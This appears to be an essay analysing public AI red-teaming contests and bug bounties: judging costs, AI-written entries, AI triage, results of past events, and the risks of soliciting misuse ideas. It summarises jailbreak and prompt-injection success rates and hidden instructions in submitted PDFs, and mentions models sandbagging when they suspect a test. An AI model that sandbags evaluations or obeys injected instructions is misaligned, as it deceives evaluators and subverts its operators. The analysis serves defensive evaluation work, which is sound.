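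The main dispute began when a security engineer submitted a series of single prompts that got past the filter and was frustrated when the panel refused them. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic failures. People then mass-produced jailbreaks to collect the smaller bounty, so the panel stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the day. This frustrated the engineer again, but after several conversations with the panel, the engineer produced systematic demonstrations and became the contest's highest earner.

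McGregor and colleagues conclude that the small bounty was worthwhile, because the engineer would otherwise have given up, but that it needed limits. An organiser can set those limits in advance, for example by paying each person for at most three small findings. Changing the rules overnight is tolerable when the panel is in the same room as the participants and can explain the change, but in an online contest, people who had spent weeks on an entry would have good reason to complain.

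The panel also struggled to decide what counted as harm. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and some were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another. The panel could consult legal experts, among others. McGregor and colleagues think it coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds. They advise developers to consider prohibiting any use of their models if they can't judge reports about it. An idea contest can likewise exclude subjects for which it has no expert.

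Many reports had the same cause. While processing them, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the filter to the model with a more permissive setting than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Judges who merge only reports with similar wording would count a fault like this many times.

The entry on legal advice shows why a prior list matters. The model card seemed to allow legal advice, but another institute document, which participants had not been given, already advised against it. The entry still deserved a reward because the contest was about errors in the card. In a contest for new kinds of harm, it should have scored poorly for novelty because the institute had already recognised the risk.

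The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks still found several reports whose data didn't support their arguments. A written misuse idea has no such record, which is another reason to have an expert check it.

McGregor and colleagues recommend that future contests use a report template, a reputation system, and a public board of successful reports to show people what the judges want. The template would suit an idea contest, but organizers should wait until after the deadline to publish the board.

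### AI-written entries

GitHub restructured its bounty for security flaws in July 2026 because the queue of reports kept growing. It cut public rewards to between $250 and $10,000 and created an invitation-only tier that pays from $1,000 to more than $30,000 (GitHub, 2026). Researchers qualify for that tier with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. To reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports, GitHub allows newcomers up to four submissions to establish a record.

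In an earlier post, GitHub said it welcomes AI tools as long as a person checks their output. It asked for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw and an impact statement, because padding from AI tools buries the finding. It also said a report is incomplete if it claims something "could lead to" harm without showing that it does.

An idea contest can copy the short format and the cap on submissions, but it can't demand proof. Reserving the best rewards for people with a track record would be a mistake, because a nurse with one excellent idea may enter only once.

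Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google's programme stopped accepting product vulnerabilities on October 1. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty payments because of the number of AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

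The Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million for flaws in widely used software since 2012, also paused. HackerOne pointed to the balance between finding flaws and having the capacity to fix them, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Because of the pause, the software project Node.js lost the money for its own bounty, as it explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

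A large volume of reports can include many good ones. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, closed their bounty in February 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. They resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March, and the quality was much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post by curl's founder on daniel.haxx.se, about 15 or 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities. That rate was as high as before the AI era or slightly higher, although the volume was double that of 2025. In a later post on the same site, the founder describes getting more than one report a day, each hundreds of lines long, and working such long hours that family members were worried.

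Good AI-written reports can take more of a reviewer's time than bad ones because reviewers can't dismiss them at a glance. This problem will probably be worse for idea contests than for the software project curl. AI tools now often supply curl's maintainers with a working demonstration they can run, but contest judges have no such test for an entry like a three-page plan to cause a bank panic.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest was easy to enter with an AI agent, and it received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks, with hundreds a day at the busiest times. Many submissions made small changes to leading entries. When a submission that broke the rules got an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it and continued with the same invalid approach. OpenAI could measure each model's performance, but judges of misuse ideas would have no such measure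 and would have to notice for themselves when many entries share a false assumption.

AI also makes some judging criteria much less useful. Anyone can now use a chatbot to make a plan clear and look rigorous, so polished, familiar entries like the one in the scoring example have become the easiest to produce. If clarity were dropped from the total, the new scheme in that example would beat the familiar one by 12 to 10 instead of losing to it.

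Entrants who put the same question to the same few models will get similar answers. The curl project already receives duplicate reports that match in more detail than human authors would produce. Before the call opens, an organiser can put its own question to several leading models a few hundred times and add the answers to its list of known ideas, so that an idea any chatbot user could get no longer counts as new. The organiser should store these answers as carefully as the entries, because the collected answers may amount to a catalogue of dangerous plans.

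A short conversation with each finalist would also help. Someone who knows how a hospital orders its drugs, for example, can answer questions about it that someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer probably can't. Talking to 60 finalists for 15 minutes each takes only 15 hours.

### AI-assisted triage

Organisers have started to use AI to sort entries as well. OpenAI couldn't inspect every Parameter Golf submission by hand, so it built a bot that monitored new ones and flagged them for human review. At HackerOne, AI agents now process close to half of all reports, mainly by closing clear duplicates, spam and reports that don't apply. Lee (2026), who runs triage at HackerOne, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simple decisions, but gives no error rates. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it.

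Elastic, a search-software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. It built a system to assess reports, though a person still makes every final decision. The system costs about $2 per report and agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports.

The 85% agreement needs to be compared with a high baseline. The system rejects roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage, and if engineers reject a similar share, a program that rejected everything would agree with them about 70% of the time. In a sample of 300 reports, after five rounds of corrections, engineers had rejected about a third of the reports that the system marked as valid (a precision of 68%).

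In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system also adopted the report's own language without checking it. If a researcher called a flaw critical, the system tended to start from that assessment. Elastic added a second AI reviewer that assesses the report before receiving the first analysis. Human judges need the same protection, and can get it by submitting their scores before they see anyone else's.

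Elastic found that the most helpful change was giving the system the rate at which engineers had accepted each category of report in the past. This makes sense for software flaws, but it could seriously undermine a search for new kinds of harm. An unfamiliar idea either has no acceptance rate or gets put in a familiar category with a low rate, so the system becomes most likely to mark down the entries that the organiser wants.

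AI reviewers can also be too confident. When somebody used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan curl's code in May 2026, the model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to the daniel.haxx.se post on the scan, curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the AI tool XBOW, advises against trusting a language model's claim that a vulnerability exists. XBOW reported 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Dolan-Gavitt credits this to fixed, rule-based checks that confirm each finding without a language model. Misuse ideas can't be checked this way, so a contest that relies on AI to judge them has only the model's opinion.

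Software can reasonably check entries for missing sections, group similar ones, and point to the closest match on the prior list. It shouldn't reject any entry for lack of novelty or plausibility. It also shouldn't be able to send messages or change scores by itself, because an entrant can hide instructions to the AI in a PDF. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its own system, and lets the AI write its analysis to storage but not act on it.

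If an organiser lets software reject entries, rereading a few of the rejects is a weak safeguard. Suppose the software rejects 1,200 entries, including five excellent ones. Someone who rereads a random 100 has only about a 35% chance of finding any of the five. Staff can test the software better by writing ten rough but original entries and mixing them in with the rest. If the software rejects half of such entries, this test will almost certainly reveal the problem.

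### How many hours judging takes

As an illustration, a contest might receive 600 entries, about as many as OpenAI received for its gpt-oss-20b contest. Two judges would each spend half an hour on every entry. Half an hour is at the low end of what Elastic's engineers need for a typical report. Experts would then spend eight hours on each of the best 60 entries.

| Task | Hours for 600 entries | Hours for 1,800 entries |
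|---|---|---|
| Two readings of half an hour each | 600 | 1,800 |
| 60 expert checks of eight hours each | 480 | 480 |
| Total | 1,080 | 2,280 |

Judging 600 entries would take one person 27 weeks at 40 hours a week. If AI tools triple the number of entries and the shortlist stays at 60, it would take 57 weeks. All the extra time would go to reading, and an entry's average chance of reaching an expert would fall from 10% to about 3%.

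Quick checks save a lot of judging time. Checking 1,800 entries for completeness, at five minutes each, takes 150 hours. If this check removes a third of them, the two readings take 1,200 hours and the total falls to 1,830 hours. Merging duplicates saves an hour of reading for each entry the judges no longer have to read separately.

An organiser can also limit the number of entries. Closing the contest after the first 1,000 would favour people who let a chatbot write their entry in an afternoon over those who spend a month on one. A limit of one or two entries per person is fairer, but it works only if people can't open several accounts. HackerOne now requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a bug bounty. The organiser of an idea contest could do the same, although some people with valuable inside knowledge may not want to give their names.

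## What past contests and events found

Public contests have produced many new examples of AI problems that organisers already knew about, and a fair number of new techniques. There is very little public evidence that they have identified new kinds of harm, but few contests asked entrants to look for them.

An organiser deciding whether to spend months on judging should distinguish new examples of known threats from new techniques. If refund fraud is already on the list of known threats, another false complaint about a broken teapot is only a new example, whereas a way to make a model write such complaints when it would normally refuse is a new technique.

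### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

OpenAI ran this contest in late 2022 and received 1,500 entries about problems with ChatGPT's answers. An internal panel awarded 20 prizes of $500 in API credits. OpenAI had not released the entries by mid-2023, when Levermore finished writing about the contest.

Rethink Priorities reports that, in one researcher's opinion, none of the entries to OpenAI's contest usefully changed the views of the company's researchers. The contest produced some more examples of known classes of problem, but fewer valuable ones than internal red-teaming and independent audits did. It did not identify any new way for the model to fail. The researcher mainly blamed mistakes in how OpenAI had set up the contest.

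This is one interviewee's opinion, and Levermore doesn't say whose. The interviewees included the contest's organiser, who would know the entries well, but also many people who had no part in the contest. The judges also worked quickly, so they could easily have missed a good idea in a badly written entry.

The contest was also a poor test of whether the public can think of new misuse, because an entry describing an ingenious crime would have earned little under two of its three criteria. One favoured risks that could arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", and the other favoured suggestions for collecting feedback from more people.

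### DEF CON 31

In August 2023, SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence ran the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists eight companies whose models participants could attack, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with the models. The three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500.

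The organisers set 21 tasks in advance. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides with initial data, lists them. For example, participants had to get a model to do arithmetic wrongly, reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a US law. Most tasks concerned errors that could hurt an ordinary user. In one of the few about misuse, participants had to get detailed instructions on secretly watching someone. That task accounted for 1,114 conversations.

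No task required participants to find a new kind of harm, but one required a new technique. Participants had to get a harmful response without using any of the known methods listed on a handout. Only 678 conversations, about 4%, were attempts at this task.

Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the organisers accepted 2,702 of them. That is an acceptance rate of 42%, but the slides give 45.39%, which would be right if graders had judged only about 5,950 submissions. The slides also give an average of 3.82 conversations per person, while the totals imply 7.8. These figures can support rough comparisons, but not conclusions that depend on a few percentage points.

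The organisers published a fuller report in 2024. According to ITPro Today, participants succeeded in 76% of submissions on faulty arithmetic, 61% on made-up places and 45% on false statements about the law. They succeeded less often at getting a model to call one group of people less valuable than another (24%) or to excuse human rights abuses (20%).

These rates show how often graders accepted a submission, not how often models failed. People submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so a 20% rate means that graders disagreed with four out of five submissions. Part of the gap between 76% and 20% may reflect how hard it is to judge one's own success, because a wrong sum is easy to recognise but people can sincerely disagree about whether an answer excuses forced labour. About 15% of all conversations led to an accepted submission, which is a better measure of how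 often people succeeded, although it combines casual attempts with serious ones.

The most useful findings concerned ordinary users and gave good reason to change priorities among known problems. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary, which says the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal use. People who spoke with authority about a topic could get a model to agree with them even when they were wrong, while one well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report and heads Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions.

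The data also gave some reassurance about a feared harm. When users wrote aggressively, the models mostly matched their tone and did not make them more extreme. In a few cases, a model calmed things down.

Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, which had both supplied models. They say they did the analysis independently, but the organisers sent the report to their partners for review before publication. The data didn't identify which vendor's model produced each answer. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied products with additional safeguards, so readers can't tell from the results which company had the most work to do. Still, Humane Intelligence made the dataset available to researchers, so others can check the conclusions.

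Organizers of later events have mostly continued to choose subjects in advance. In 2024, Singapore's government asked people to look for biased stereotypes, and it chose a different subject for its 2026 event, according to IMDA, the agency that published the results. The 2024 DEF CON contest on the OLMo model was an exception. CSET (2024) describes it as "less flashy and more procedural" than its predecessor.

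### OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b challenge

OpenAI's 2025 challenge on Kaggle had more prize money and a more open question. Ten winning teams received $50,000 each. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, reports more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, or about one entry for every ten participants. If "participants" means people who signed up, Levermore's rule, which predicted 10,000, was much closer than the number of entries suggests.

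The judges came from several AI labs, including OpenAI. They scored entries on criteria including the severity and breadth of the harm, novelty and reproducibility, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI also listed topics of interest, such as deception, hidden goals, sabotage, data theft and sandbagging. These are mostly ways a model can misbehave, rather than crimes a person might commit with one. As Weedon pointed out, the call was for vulnerabilities that can lead to harm, not for the harms themselves. An organiser should expect a call like that to bring in new techniques.

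Most of the detail about the results comes from entrants, and four entries have public descriptions that are clear enough to classify.

| Entry | Result | Subject | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic AI and University College London | One of ten winners | Flaws that appear when a model works as an agent | New way of testing for a known problem |
| Charles Ye and a colleague | Prize or honourable mention | Failure to respect the ranking of instructions | New technique, with an explanation of why it works |
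| Nils Durner | Honourable mention | Sandbagging when a model suspects a test, among other flaws | New evidence on a topic that OpenAI had listed |
| Shuo Chen and team | Top 20 | Weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning | New techniques within a known problem |

Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, says its own entry revealed "never before discoverable" vulnerabilities. In one test, an attack succeeded 67% of the time against the model working as an agent but never against the model alone, which is a good reason to test whole systems. However, Gray Swan had paid people to attack agents with simulated tools five months earlier, so the general problem was well known.

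Durner, another entrant, liked the entry by Ye and a colleague best and describes it in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The flaw also affected o4-mini, another OpenAI model. A closely related family of attacks had appeared in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* the month before the contest opened. The newest part of the entry was probably its explanation, which used measurements of the model's internal activity.

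In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Durner, an entrant, quotes the jury's praise for "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging". The call had mentioned that subject, so the jury was praising a contribution to an existing research topic.

None of the four entries describes a new kind of harm, but they are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of more than 600. Their authors had reasons to publicise them, and only the Holistic AI entry definitely won a main prize. Fifteen teams presented their work at a closing symposium, and at least some of the full entries are on Kaggle. Someone could settle much of the question in a week by classifying all ten winners.

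Weedon criticized the contest in its first days, so the criticism concerns its design rather than its results. Weedon praised OpenAI for asking the wider community, but wanted it to publish more about what happens to findings, including which risks it chooses to reduce and why. OpenAI had said that every new issue "can become a reusable test". Unless it later reports which tests it built, outsiders can't tell whether the findings changed anything.

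Weedon also noted that the call didn't emphasise harms that already worry many people, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Leaving them out was reasonable if OpenAI wanted to find unfamiliar problems, but it means the results give a distorted picture of the model's most serious risks.

People can download and modify gpt-oss-20b, so OpenAI can't fix or recall copies already in use. Findings therefore can't protect anyone from a person who keeps an old copy, but they can still improve the next model and help people who build products with this one.

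### The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan challenge

The agent challenge of spring 2025 is the best example of a high-volume contest. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and succeeded about 62,000 times. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 participants, or less than $3 per success. The ten best performers also won fast-tracked job interviews at the company and the institute.

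Participants eventually produced all 44 target behaviours in every model, and the best attackers probably ran out of targets. Each of the top five had exactly 924 distinct successes, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a distinct success means one behaviour in one model, the maximum was 968 (44 behaviours in 22 models). Five people are very unlikely to tie by chance at such a high number. An organiser who wants to learn more from attackers this skilled should add harder targets or pay for methods that nobody else has used.

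Many successes were also close copies of one another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on at least five behaviours and two models, so the number of different techniques must be far smaller than 62,000. Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to work on the others, which gives developers an easy way to decide which to examine first.

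The challenge was much better at comparing known weaknesses. Attack success rates ranged from 1.47% for the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time when hidden in material that an agent reads and 5.7% of the time when typed directly into the chat. A developer could reasonably use that difference to decide where to assign its engineers.

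Organisers who publish such rates need to explain what they divided by. The 27.1% and 5.7% come from the paper, whose average for all attacks is 12.7%. Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives only 3.4%. The paper counts sessions, while Gray Swan's ranking of models counts chats, so a reader who took one number from each would see a difference that comes only from the counting.

The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late in the competition, when participants had already practised on other models. According to the paper, this may have raised o3's success rate.

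The organisers turned 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most models broke the rules on nearly all behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. The sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks to test their later models.

### Anthropic's fixed-target bounties

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its bounties. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first round with 800 applications, 405 invitations and about 183 active participants. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) looking for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, despite a reward of up to $15,000.

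This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the prototype safeguard refused too many harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged. A filter that blocked every question would also have survived, but it would be useless.

In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, participants attacked a more practical version of the safeguards, and it took five days for anyone to pass every level. They found one universal jailbreak and another method that Anthropic judged to be borderline. The vetted group had not found a universal jailbreak, but it attacked different safeguards, so this doesn't show that open events are better.

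Participants also had an advantage over criminals because software immediately checked whether their answers were detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. The software's errors included refusing to grade about 10% of submissions on one question, though Anthropic estimated that fixing the errors would have changed only 0.26% of results overall.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives results for four later tests. In the table below, a serious flaw means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

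| Safeguard | Attempts | Serious flaws | Attempts per serious flaw | Universal jailbreaks found in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4 |
| Single filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 |

The newer systems look better, but the flaw counts are small. Even if the production version had been no better than the older system, people would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be luck.

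A bounty that finds no flaws is also weak evidence that none exist. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Someone who saw only the bounty's result would have thought the system was much safer than it was.

Anthropic's testing found two families of attack that its older system handled badly, so the company replaced its separate filters for requests and answers with one that considers them together. The attacks were new techniques within a known problem. It is less clear how much bounty participants contributed, because the company's own staff and outside specialists also attacked its systems.

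### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI gave no results from the earlier rounds of its biological bounty when it made the programme permanent in July 2026. The announcement doesn't say whether anyone had won, how many people had tried or how long they had spent.

OpenAI disclosed more about its work with the UK AI Security Institute. From May to August 2025, the institute's specialists attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in repeated rounds. OpenAI says this work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. The specialists had advantages that bounty entrants usually lack, including roughly weekly meetings and versions of the system that OpenAI configured for them, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between experts and the public. They do show that OpenAI can publish the number of reports and what resulted from them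 without revealing how the attacks worked.

Within days of the launch of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, DIGIT found that it had paid two rewards averaging $500. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* later counted six rewards in total, with an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is the minimum, every reward in that period must have been $250. If the first two rewards averaged $500 and the other four were $250 each, OpenAI had paid about $2,000 altogether.

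OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the safety programme, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The safety bounty's rate was probably about two a month, or lower if it began in July 2025, as stated in the essay. The July date may refer to a private trial, because OpenAI announced the bounty publicly the following March.

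The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that few researchers know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules strictly to save money. The exclusion of most jailbreaks must also have kept the number of rewards down. Publishing the number of rejected reports would help a great deal, because six rewards from ten reports would suggest that few people were interested, while six from a thousand would suggest strict rules or very poor reports.

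An outside test gives the robustness explanation some support. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300. But the test covered jailbreaks, which the Safety Bug Bounty mostly doesn't reward, so OpenAI's agents may still have many of the flaws the bounty covers.

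### Are crowds better at counting than discovering?

In 2023, Levermore expected crowds to be better at showing which problems are common than at revealing new ones. Much more evidence is available now.

| Call | Response | Awards | Did it ask for new kinds of harm? | What the organisers or entrants reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | 1,500 entries | $10,000 in credits | Partly | More examples of known problems |
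| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 people | Three graphics cards | No | Examples of known problems, and their relative frequency |
| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | Hundreds of entries | Up to $250,000 in credits | Yes | New types of risk, which OpenAI did not name |
| OLMo contest, 2024 | 200 reports | $7,400 | Partly | Systematic flaws, and a new warning in the model card |
| UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | No | 62,000 examples and some recurring techniques |
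| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | More than 600 entries | $500,000 | Partly | New techniques within known problems |
| Anthropic's first bounty and public demo, 2024–25 | 183 and 339 active people | $55,000 for the demo | No | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
| OpenAI's biological bounties, 2025–26 | Not published | Not published | No | No results |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | Not published | Six rewards | Partly | Number and size of rewards |

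Only some kinds of contest can measure how often an attack works. The organiser has to give participants the same tasks and record failures as well as successes. Gray Swan did this, so its results can be used to compare models. An idea contest has no record of failed attempts, so OpenAI could not learn from the many persuasion entries in its Preparedness Challenge how often such attempts would succeed.

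These figures show what enthusiasts do for prizes, not how many criminals are trying the same thing. If a developer mainly wants to compare models, a small professional team may be better than a crowd. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of an attack, which is easier to interpret than a success rate from thousands of people with different skills.

The claim about discovery is harder to test because only the Preparedness Challenge asked directly for new kinds of harm, and OpenAI kept nearly all the evidence private. The contests marked "partly" gave entrants some room to propose new harms, but their criteria or topic lists encouraged other things. Contests that paid people to break a model in 44 specified ways do not justify concluding that the public has no new ideas.

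A contest can find something important even if almost all of its entries are familiar. If one entry in 500 describes a new kind of harm, a contest with 600 entries has about a 70% chance of receiving at least one such entry.

If the researcher was right that there were no such entries among the 1,500 in the ChatGPT contest, the rate for that call was probably below one in 500. At one in 500, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none. A call that asked specifically about misuse, and judges who read more slowly, might find many more.

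Contest entries can look less original in the public record than they were because organisers keep some of them confidential. An organiser can safely publish a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes, but has good reason to withhold a new way to harm hospital patients. Suppose a contest receives 100 familiar examples and four new kinds of harm, and the organiser publishes only 50 of the familiar examples. Outsiders would wrongly conclude that the contest found nothing new.

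Organisers could correct this without publishing any ideas. After judging, they could report how many entries were further examples, how many contained new techniques and how many described new kinds of harm, and let an outside expert check a sample.

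## Whether asking for dangerous ideas does more harm than good

A contest can find a new kind of harm and still make the world more dangerous if the idea reaches someone willing to use it. Long before anyone held a contest about AI, two well-known bloggers asked the public for terrorist plots, and critics raised this objection.

### Two calls for terrorist plots

On April 1, 2006, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers of his blog for "the most unlikely, yet still plausible, terrorist attack scenarios". Entrants had to assume 20 to 30 unskilled attackers with about $500,000. The post had 580 comments after three weeks, according to *Movie Plot Threat Contest*, and 892 by the time Schneier announced a winner in *Movie-Plot Threat Contest Winner*. He printed all the comments on 195 double-sided pages and bound them as "The Big Book of Terrorist Plots".

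In 2023, OpenAI similarly asked for ideas about misuse that was unique but still probable. Schneier gave entrants more of a threat model by specifying the attackers' number, skill and budget. But he was making fun of security policies built around specific, frightening stories, and he could not protect anyone from the plots he received.

In August 2007 the economist Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, asked readers of his New York Times blog how they would attack if they were terrorists. The post had just under 600 comments by early the next afternoon, according to TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror*. Many commenters attacked Levitt instead of suggesting plots. In Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II*, Levitt said the post had brought in more hate mail than anything in almost a decade.

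*New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest* (Schneier, 2007) quotes Levitt describing the exercise as "a form of public service". Levitt presumed that far more opponents of terrorism than terrorists read the blog, so defenders could prepare for the attacks before they happened.

### The shared defence and its weak point

Schneier and Levitt both argued that attackers already have plenty of ideas. Schneier had received emails from people who thought their plots were too terrifying to post, and from others who accused him of helping terrorists. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* (2006), he argued that both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists lack only good ideas. He thought "good terrorist ideas are a dime a dozen" and the hard part is execution. Some of the plots needed little skill or equipment, yet the United States had seen no major attack since 2001. Schneier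 concluded that finding recruits, coordinating a plan and carrying it out must be harder than people think.

Levitt made the same observation about the quiet years but was less sure of the reason. He suggested the terrorists might be incompetent or might not be trying to cause terror. If few people want to carry out attacks, a lack of attacks doesn't show that attacks are difficult.

This defence can also imply that the call is useless as well as harmless, because people fighting terrorism may already know the ideas too. Levitt told TechNewsWorld that the plots would teach terrorists nothing, and he suspected that they were "all old-hat" to people fighting terrorism.

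A contest that rewards novelty can't fully rely on this defence, because ideas that are new to the organiser may also be new to attackers. Herbert Strauss, a security analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechNewsWorld that the dangerous case is one in which somebody knows of a little-known vulnerability and terrorists learn about it from the blog before the government can act. Strauss agreed that Levitt's post could inspire an attack, but said a novel could too.

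The economist Atanu Dey gave a fuller reply in Deeshaa's *When Smart People Have Stupid Ideas*. Dey compared Levitt's reasoning to the economists' joke that a $20 bill on the pavement must be fake, because otherwise somebody would have picked it up. Even if people collectively have thought of every plot, each person has thought of only a few, so pooling the ideas gives each reader many new ones.

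A simple calculation supports Dey. Suppose there are 100 workable plots and an attacker has thought of five of them at random. The chance that those five include any of the ten best is only about 42%. If an organiser ranks all 100 and publishes the top ten, the attacker gets all ten. So even when ideas are plentiful, a particular person can still lack good ones, and the judges' ranking identifies them.

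One of Dey's readers objected that a terrorist needs only one idea and can surely think of one without help. This objection is good if all workable plots are about equally harmful, but much weaker if the deadliest plot would kill a hundred times as many people as the average one.

Dey also pointed out that terrorists aren't the only people who might use the list. Disturbed individuals and copycats who may never have planned anything could act on an idea because they came across it. Levitt's point about his readership doesn't answer this concern, because peaceful people vastly outnumber terrorists in the general population too, and a handful of terrorists can still do great damage.

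### Are attackers short of ideas?

Al-Qaeda offers a rare chance to check this, because outsiders have read some of its internal messages. In Kabul, the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers that the seller said had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, head of the group's military committee. The computers led to the discovery of an April 15, 1999 message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, quotes the message at length.

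Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make. People often cite this message as proof that public warnings can give attackers ideas. It is one of the clearest recorded cases of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

It isn't clear which warnings al-Zawahiri meant. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have meant those of the US defence secretary, William Cohen. In 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said instead that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. If Tenet was right, al-Qaeda was copying another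 attacker and the warnings mattered less.

There is also good evidence that the group's ambition predated the message. Bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's weapons programmes to a long-standing ambition among its leaders, and the Long War Journal (2005) notes that one of the group's chemists was already working independently before April 1999. The warnings may have steered the group towards a particular kind of weapon, but they probably didn't create its wish to kill large numbers of people.

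A public ranking of misuse ideas could do harm even if attackers have endless options, because they still have to choose one. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, al-Qaeda's planning concentrated on strategic weapons that could cause mass casualties rather than cruder ones that were easier to get. A list that experts have ranked by severity would be useful to a group that selective.

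Later events support the other half of Schneier's argument. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way", but the first scientist he recruited couldn't obtain the necessary materials, complained about money, and lost the job in 2000. The group abandoned its laboratory after the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and equipment, but its attempt to spread anthrax failed because it had only a harmless strain used in vaccines.

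A US commission later concluded that al-Qaeda had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, so failure wasn't inevitable. Still, coming up with the idea took the group almost no effort, while two years of work on carrying it out produced no attack. Two groups are a small sample, and both were attempting something unusually difficult. For ordinary crimes such as fraud, attackers seem to have enough ideas and the ability to use them, since OpenAI's own investigator found that most scammers who use AI are scaling up old tricks.

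### Whether AI makes execution cheap

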